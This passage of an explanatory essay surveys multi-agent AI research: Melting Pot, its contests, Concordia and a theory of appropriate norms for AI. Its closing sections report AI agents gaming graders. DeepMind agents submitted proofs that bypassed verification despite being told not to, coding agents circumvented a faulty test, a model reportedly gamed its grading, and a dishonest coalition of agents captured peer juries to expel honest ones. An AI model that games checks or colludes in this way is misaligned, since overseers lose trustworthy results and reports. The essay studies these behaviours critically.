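More races reduced discrimination, and only agents with memory discriminated less at the end of an episode than at the start. Even these agents did not reliably choose cooperators, although the badges gave them the information to do so. Reducing bias in the training community also reduced discrimination, roughly in proportion. The proportional effect surprised the researchers, because an agent that maximises its reward should fully exploit even a weak link between colour and behaviour. They suspect that agents hedge because a random sample of players often breaks the pattern.

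Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues do not claim to explain racism or sexism, and they write that it is unknown how much real discrimination works this way. The result applies more directly to AI, because nobody programmed the agents to care about colour, and they remained biased even when they could remember individuals.

### Melting Pot

Agents that train together can do well simply because they have adapted to each other. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a set of tests to detect this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Duéñez-Guzmán is one of the paper's four equal first authors. The paper gives the example of a maker of self-driving cars, who cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and must prepare them for drivers they have never encountered.

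Each test follows a formula: substrate + background population = scenario. The substrate is the physical game world, which agents may explore as much as they like in training. The background population consists of unfamiliar players, whom the researchers trained separately and keep for testing. The agents under test are the focal population, and their score is their average reward:

focal per-capita return = total reward of the focal players / number of focal players

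The background players' rewards do not count toward the score. In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, which tests whether the focal players keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority and have to adapt to the majority. A universalization test fills every place with copies of one agent to see what happens when everyone behaves the same way.

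Clean Up, a seven-player version of the river game above, shows how much the right behaviour depends on the company:

- Three focal agents visit four altruists who spend nearly all their time cleaning. The best choice is to eat.
- Four focal agents host three free riders who never clean. The focal group has to keep the river clean by itself, whichever of its members happen to be present.
- Five focal agents host two wary cooperators, each of whom cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning. Two focal agents must start. One of them can then leave, because each wary cooperator still sees two others at work. If both leave, the strangers stop too.
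- Seven copies of one agent play together. An agent that only eats or only cleans will do badly.

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. The researchers tested A3C, a well-established learning algorithm; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, which was designed for several agents. To make games comparable, they rescaled the rewards so that the worst agent in each scenario scored 0 and the best scored 1. The worst was usually an agent that acted at random, and the best was usually an "exploiter" that had trained on the test itself. V-MPO came first on average, followed by OPRE and A3C, though all three did about equally well in mixed-motive games. None learned the cooking games, in which players prepare dishes together.

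The researchers also trained "prosocial" versions, which maximised the group's average reward instead of each agent's own. These did worse overall. In Stag Hunt, for example, prosocial A3C and OPRE matched the selfish versions in training but scored close to random with strangers. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Sharing rewards also makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Background players also generally earned more alongside prosocial agents, which the main score does not measure.

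*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. Duéñez-Guzmán is again one of four equal contributors. This time a modified A3C, now called ACB, ranked first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers attribute this mainly to a new component in ACB that rescales rewards during learning, which V-MPO already had in 2021. An engineering detail can thus determine which algorithm looks more socially skilled. Prosocial agents were again weaker overall but did best in several games, including Stag Hunt, where some of them had failed in 2021. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that agents need to cooperate or protect themselves depending on whom they meet, which is narrower than the claim that selfish agents are more robust.

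### The 2023 contest

The NeurIPS 2023 machine-learning conference hosted a public contest based on Melting Pot. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that the contest attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Duéñez-Guzmán is fifth among the paper's 26 authors and is listed with the organisers rather than the contestants.

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare" with many kinds of partner. Teams submitted agents for four games: Clean Up; an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma; a berry-planting game in which players prefer different colours; and Territory, in which players claim walls and can eliminate each other. In the development phase, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios. In the next phase, 23 teams received scores on 12 of 51 hidden scenarios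 and could still adjust their agents. The final ranking used all 51, with 80 episodes per submission. Eight of the 23 teams beat the best baseline, taken from the algorithms in the 2022 tests.

The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game, with no learning. In Territory, its agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing a harmless beam used to claim walls. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the routine as a stranger and tried to eliminate it. In Clean Up, they lined up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the water became cleaners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred to collect the resources for defection. Another leading team combined learning with prepared strategies, including its own colouring routine for recognising teammates. Other successful entries shaped the rewards during training or combined reinforcement learning with imitation.

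High-ranking teams often left the background players with little reward, and the problem was worst among hand-written entries. The top two teams also did very badly in some games but made up for it in others. Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. First, they had expected learning agents, which would not exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, and had not allowed for people writing rules that did. Second, ranking teams game by game would have stopped them from winning on a few strong results. Third, using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial play. They also suspect that the hidden scenarios resembled the public ones too closely. They still consider the contest a success because several learning methods improved on the baselines, but they describe Melting Pot as unsolved.

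The contest score rewarded agents for achieving their own goals and ignored social welfare, which was part of the organisers' definition. This weakness was present from the start, since the first Clean Up scenario above rewards agents for living off altruists. Leibo and colleagues had explained in 2021 that they chose this approach to have one clear measure for comparing algorithms. Agapiou and colleagues added that a total over all players would always be zero in purely competitive games. Both papers recommended also measuring what happens to the background players, but the contest ranking did not include this.

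### Fixed partners and small worlds

The background players in Melting Pot do not learn. Some, like the wary cooperators, react to what others do, but they follow the same policy throughout. The tests can therefore show whether an agent adapts to a stranger, but not what happens when both keep adapting to each other, as people and AI systems would. But because the policies are fixed, every algorithm faces the same partners, and researchers can compare the results. Leibo and colleagues expect the tests to get harder over time, as better agents become new background players.

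The worlds are also simple. An agent typically sees an area of 11 by 11 squares, has fewer than a dozen actions and cannot talk. The designers kept the physical world familiar so that they could attribute an agent's failure to the unfamiliar agents around it. Agapiou and colleagues accept that researchers will still need to measure the effects of AI in real societies, but offer simulation as a way to consider those effects earlier.

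Scores can mislead even within the suite, and Agapiou and colleagues themselves reported two examples. In one cooking scenario the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of the skilled background players. In a coin-collecting game all the algorithms appeared to do well only because the random agent did so badly, and none had learned to cooperate. Failures in Melting Pot are therefore more informative than high scores. An agent that cannot cope with simple, unfamiliar players in an environment it knows well has a real weakness, while a high score may come from a signal that agents use to recognise one another.

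*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), a contest paper, extends the emphasis on unfamiliar partners to agents built on language models.

### Cooperation from varied training partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that varied partners can lead selfish agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The 2023 SVO experiment had produced only defection in that game. Duéñez-Guzmán is not an author of the 2026 paper.

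The agents played 100 rounds per game. Half of the games were against another learning agent and half against a fixed player defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Many of these fixed players therefore responded to how the agent treated them, unlike the training partners in the 2023 work. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing. Under these conditions, agents trained with either of two learning algorithms learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed players or told the agents who their opponent was, the agents defected.

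Weis and colleagues traced the cause in three steps. An agent trained against many fixed players learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This made it open to extortion. A new agent trained against it learned to steer it into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. No agent needed an SVO or any other built-in concern for its partner.

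Alexander Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers should train their AI agents with a similar "mixed pool" of partners. The experiments used small networks in a single two-player game, although VentureBeat described the method as training a large language model. The experiments did not include larger groups or a shared resource like the river in Clean Up, where withholding cooperation from one free rider also hurts everyone else.

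## The theory of appropriateness and its language-model simulations

The agents in Melting Pot cannot talk, and they start with no knowledge of human life. Language models make up for both limitations, and in 2023 Duéñez-Guzmán helped build Concordia, a software library that uses them to simulate groups of people. He is sixth of ten authors on the paper that introduced it. A theory of appropriate behaviour followed in December 2024, using the same account as Concordia of how a person decides what to do.

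### People played by language models

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* that a Concordia simulation works like a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent describes in plain English what it wants to do, such as make breakfast. A special agent called the game master decides what happens and what each agent observes. It also resolves conflicts between actions and tracks the quantities the researcher cares about. In an economic simulation, for example, it could record how much money everyone has and reject a purchase that an agent cannot afford. One example supplied with the Concordia library is a small-town election in which an agent runs a smear campaign against a candidate.

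A whole life history would not fit into a language model's input, so each agent has a searchable memory. Before the agent acts, separate components retrieve and summarise what is relevant. One component might cover who the agent is, another its plan and another what it has just seen. The model uses these summaries to write the next action.

The design follows James March and Johan Olsen, two scholars of institutions, who held that people generally act as though they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. For a nurse who finds a wallet on a bus, the model might generate the answers that she has found a stranger's property, that she is someone who values being trusted, and that such a person gives the wallet to the driver.

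A reward-maximising agent would weigh the cash against the chance of getting caught, but a Concordia agent receives no reward. Its behaviour changes when new memories change the text that the model continues, so it can enter an unfamiliar situation without retraining. It may still pursue a goal, but only because the text describes a person who has one.

Vezhnevets and colleagues expected models trained on so much human culture to answer the three questions fairly realistically, but they called this a hypothesis. They wrote that researchers had no agreed standard for deciding when a simulated result applies to real people, and that finding one should be the field's highest priority. If A causes B in a simulation, researchers still have to test whether it does in the real world.

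*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesign of the library that lets users assemble the game master from interchangeable components, as they would any other agent. Duéñez-Guzmán is not among the paper's nine authors.

### The Concordia contest

Duéñez-Guzmán took part in the contest held at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* lists him tenth among its eighteen lead authors. The contest tested whether language-model agents could cooperate with strangers in situations they had not seen before. Teams wrote only the scaffolding, which is the code that stores memories, does arithmetic and selects what the model reads. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using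 a better one.

The agents faced five kinds of situation. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants discussed and then played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the strike, enough workers had to stop work to win higher wages for everyone, but those who kept working could earn a wage in the meantime. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes a minority among unfamiliar players. This time the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains to share with others, so agents had fewer chances to exploit altruists.

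The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. However, the separate effect of each skill is uncertain because there were only 14 hidden scenarios and each type of situation called for several skills at once.

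The low scores are also partly due to the model, Gemma 2, which sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Gemma 2 is far behind the systems of 2026, so the contest is weak evidence about what those systems can do. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had tailored their agents to the public ones.

### How people know what is appropriate

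Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) present the larger theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Duéñez-Guzmán is ninth of the paper's fourteen authors. They start from the question "how can we live together?" and answer that a shared sense of appropriate conduct helps people who disagree deeply avoid or settle conflicts.

In their model, a person's brain samples a likely continuation of what has happened so far, as a language model does. They call this operation predictive pattern completion. March and Olsen's three questions organise the process, and the answers to the first two shape the continuation that becomes the action.

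The formal setting resembles the decision problems of safe reinforcement learning, but with no reward or cost in it. At time t the world is in a state sₜ and gives each person an observation. Everyone then acts, and the next state depends on the current state and on all the actions together:

oₜ ~ O(· | sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ and aₜ are the lists of everyone's observations and actions, O and T are probability distributions, and ~ means "drawn at random from". Observations and actions are text. For example, an action could be a command to throw an axe, and an observation could be the news that it missed. Leibo and colleagues consider this format fully general because people can describe any action in words.

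The theory defines norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, such as wearing a certain colour to funerals. A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. Sanctioning can itself be a convention, and when it is customary even among strangers, the behaviour it encourages is a norm. If people customarily frown at anyone who talks during a film, keeping quiet in the cinema is a norm, even for people who have never been frowned at.

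People can state explicit norms as rules, as they do in laws and proverbs. They follow implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to state them exactly. Friends and family also rely on their shared history, such as who paid for dinner last time.

In the theory of appropriateness, sanctions do more than the fines in Duéñez-Guzmán's punishment models, which lower what a cheat earns. A sanction such as a frown also shows onlookers what people in that place expect, which affects how they complete the pattern next time.

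Leibo and colleagues chose five facts that any such theory has to explain:

- Appropriateness depends on the situation, on people's roles and on their culture. Someone may joke about their own father's faults, but a friend who agrees too warmly causes offence.
- It is arbitrary, in the sense that a group could have settled on something else. People can still care about it intensely: one group of religious dissenters accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three.
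- Acting appropriately is usually automatic. People lower their voices indoors without thinking about it.
- Standards can change quickly, although some last for generations. In an experiment by Centola and colleagues, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25%.
- People sanction inappropriate behaviour, often when it has not harmed them. Six-year-olds will give something up to punish selfishness between two other children.

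Pattern completion fits these facts quite well. A completion varies with its context, needs no deliberation, reflects the precedents a person has absorbed and shifts as new ones arrive. But the researchers picked the facts as targets for the model, so the fit is not an independent test. An older theory of habit would also explain why people lower their voices without thinking. A lifelike Concordia simulation would not show that brains work by pattern completion either, since a program trained on human writing should reproduce human customs whether or not they do. Leibo and colleagues ask readers to judge the theory by its usefulness for designing AI, and do not claim that it describes how people really are.

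### The comedy writer and the customer-service representative

Two apps on a phone could run on the same language model, one as a comedy-writing assistant and the other as technical support. Either could do the other's job, but a user who opens the comedy app has accepted different rules of conversation. If they ask it about a broken printer and it makes jokes, it's fair to question their choice of app.

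Leibo and colleagues complain that developers too often make their systems talk like a corporate customer-service representative in every setting. This style suits a company's help desk, but not a comedy writer or a game set in a violent fantasy world. They think that trying to please every audience with a single standard would satisfy none of them.

Leibo and colleagues extend this into a case against alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Part of their objection is that the old parables about machines that grant wishes too literally are unrealistic. Early researchers worried that a cleaning robot would throw away a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers because its designers had not written every common-sense exception into its reward. A language model can already infer that somebody probably owns the phone, and its users can tell it to behave as a human cleaner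 would.

They also reject an assumption they find behind much alignment work, that people share some deep objective and disagree only through misunderstanding. Their clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky imagined religious fundamentalists and an atheist who each accept, on reflection, that they should not build their own values into a superintelligent machine. Leibo and colleagues doubt that better reasoning would make such disagreements disappear. People's moralities are full of particulars, and any core that all cultures share would contain too little to guide much conduct. Societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures and norms for handling conflict. Every decision about a shared AI system will disappoint some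 people, and those people have to remain willing to take part.

This is a strong argument against searching for one set of human values, but much alignment research involves no such search. A company that wants its support bot to stop inventing refund policies needs the bot to follow instructions reliably, not a theory of what humanity wants. A community that has chosen its own norms needs the same reliability. The theory addresses whose standards a system should follow more than how to make sure that it follows them. Leibo and colleagues mention research limited to whether a system does what its user intends, and they object that it treats the problem as one between a single person and a machine. That is a fair criticism of the research's scope, but it does not solve the technical problem of making a system reliably do what it is told.

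### Who sets the norms

Their alternative gives groups of every size some control over their own systems. A developer would train a general base model, and others would adapt copies of it to particular apps and communities. This would decentralise post-training, in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text. Users would adjust a system by sanctioning it, or by sanctioning one another where it could observe them. They also envisage people and machines sanctioning each other, and norms for societies made up only of machines. Companies would set guidelines for their base models and apps, and governments would set overarching standards.

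Leibo and colleagues concede at some length that communities can have bad norms. People once treated slavery as appropriate, and a sense of what is proper can keep people from discussing an unpopular dictatorship. Even the everyday self-sacrifice that Leibo and colleagues praise can be unfair. They cite research by Babcock and colleagues, who found that women are more likely than men to volunteer for thankless tasks at work, to be asked to do them and to accept when asked. An assistant that had learned an office's norms perfectly might repeat this pattern, for example by asking women more often than men to take the minutes.

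A critic could add that decentralisation doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide which groups count as communities, who speaks for them, and how to protect outsiders whom their AI affects. The company that owns the base model would also keep considerable power, since everyone else works within the limits it sets. The best defence of decentralisation is that a single universal standard has the same weaknesses and imposes them on everyone, whereas people can leave a community or point to a neighbouring one that does better. That defence works for a comedy app but is much weaker for someone who cannot leave, such as an employee or a child.

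Catastrophic risk is harder to fit into the theory. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, and they treat avoiding this as a goal that people of all cultures share. Leibo and colleagues reply that the real dispute is about how to spend resources now, and that long chains of hypothetical reasoning will only persuade some people. Both claims could be true and the danger still real, because an argument's popularity is poor evidence about what a machine will do. Their account of progress also assumes that groups can try out new norms and fail without endangering everyone else. A catastrophe would break that assumption, as would a system powerful enough to ignore courts and public disapproval. They could answer that their scheme lets governments impose common safety rules on every base model. But governments would then have to agree on at least one minimal, universal standard,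 and their case against alignment gives little reason to expect such agreement.

### When agents game the grader

Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful AI systems had emerged from imitating human language, not from reinforcement learning. This reasonably described the source of the models' general knowledge, although developers were already using some reinforcement learning to turn them into assistants. Developers have since used it far more, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This brings back the old problem of rewards that do not quite measure what designers want. Google reported in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model had, in rare cases during training, tried to game its grading.

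The DeepMind experiment in which agents cheated on mathematical conjectures shows how a system can understand a rule and still break it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that all the agents were told not to try to bypass verification and that any submission that did so would be rejected. But agents could see that cheats' proofs passed the automatic grader and entered a shared library, and some concluded that the threat was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because cheats kept claiming the problems first with a fraction of the effort. About 5% of the agents hesitated and then joined in, 9% cheated without hesitating, and 62% never noticed.

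The theory of appropriateness explains part of this rather well. Breaking the written rule did not regularly draw disapproval, and the grader visibly gave credit for cheating, so the agents had grounds to treat cheating as acceptable. The same episode undermines the theory's optimistic view of misspecified goals, because these agents knew what the organisers meant and the flaw in the grader still led some of them to pursue credit instead of mathematics. The experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning had made them more inclined to do so.

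Separate experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), support the same conclusion. Vaid gave AI coding agents a faulty automated test and told them not to circumvent it. In one team experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing that the grader had accepted a colleague's shortcut, compared with 4% of those who had seen only legitimate work. Even when a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents still submitted one. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

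### Sanctions among machines

Leibo and colleagues had predicted that sanctioning could work as well for suitably designed AI as for people. Among the DeepMind agents that reported the cheating, one also declared a boycott until the organisers restored integrity, and another denounced the whole exercise on the public message board. The reports and protests had no effect because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel and the agents could not remove false proofs or penalise those who submitted them.

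Disapproval alone may have little effect on an AI agent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, points out that some agents keep no memory from one task to the next and lose little by being unpopular. It therefore uses sanctions mainly to contain offenders, for example by limiting how much they can contribute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says it is still unknown whether a reproach from one agent changes another's later conduct, and suggests testing this in simulations.

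Sanctions work better when they have consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) covers a later DeepMind paper, posted on 4 December, which again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures. Across more than 200 simulations, fraudulent proofs made up 44% to 50% of the total when the agents had no governance tools. With those tools, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agent. This is good evidence that agents can police a shared library, but weaker evidence that they can teach each other norms, since an expelled agent may not have learned anything.

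The benefits of self-government can also depend on abundant resources. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a limited resource could write their own rules and fine or exile members who took too much. When the resource was abundant, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there was too little to keep everyone alive, this advantage disappeared, and how readily agents sacrificed one another depended partly on a single sentence in the researchers' framing of the situation.

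Among the DeepMind agents, a dishonest coalition of about half the population could take over the juries and use them to expel honest agents, though independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted better. In mathematics, an outsider can still show that the coalition is wrong, because a proof is either valid or not. No such check exists for manners or humour, where the theory alone offers no way to tell a takeover from an ordinary change of norms.
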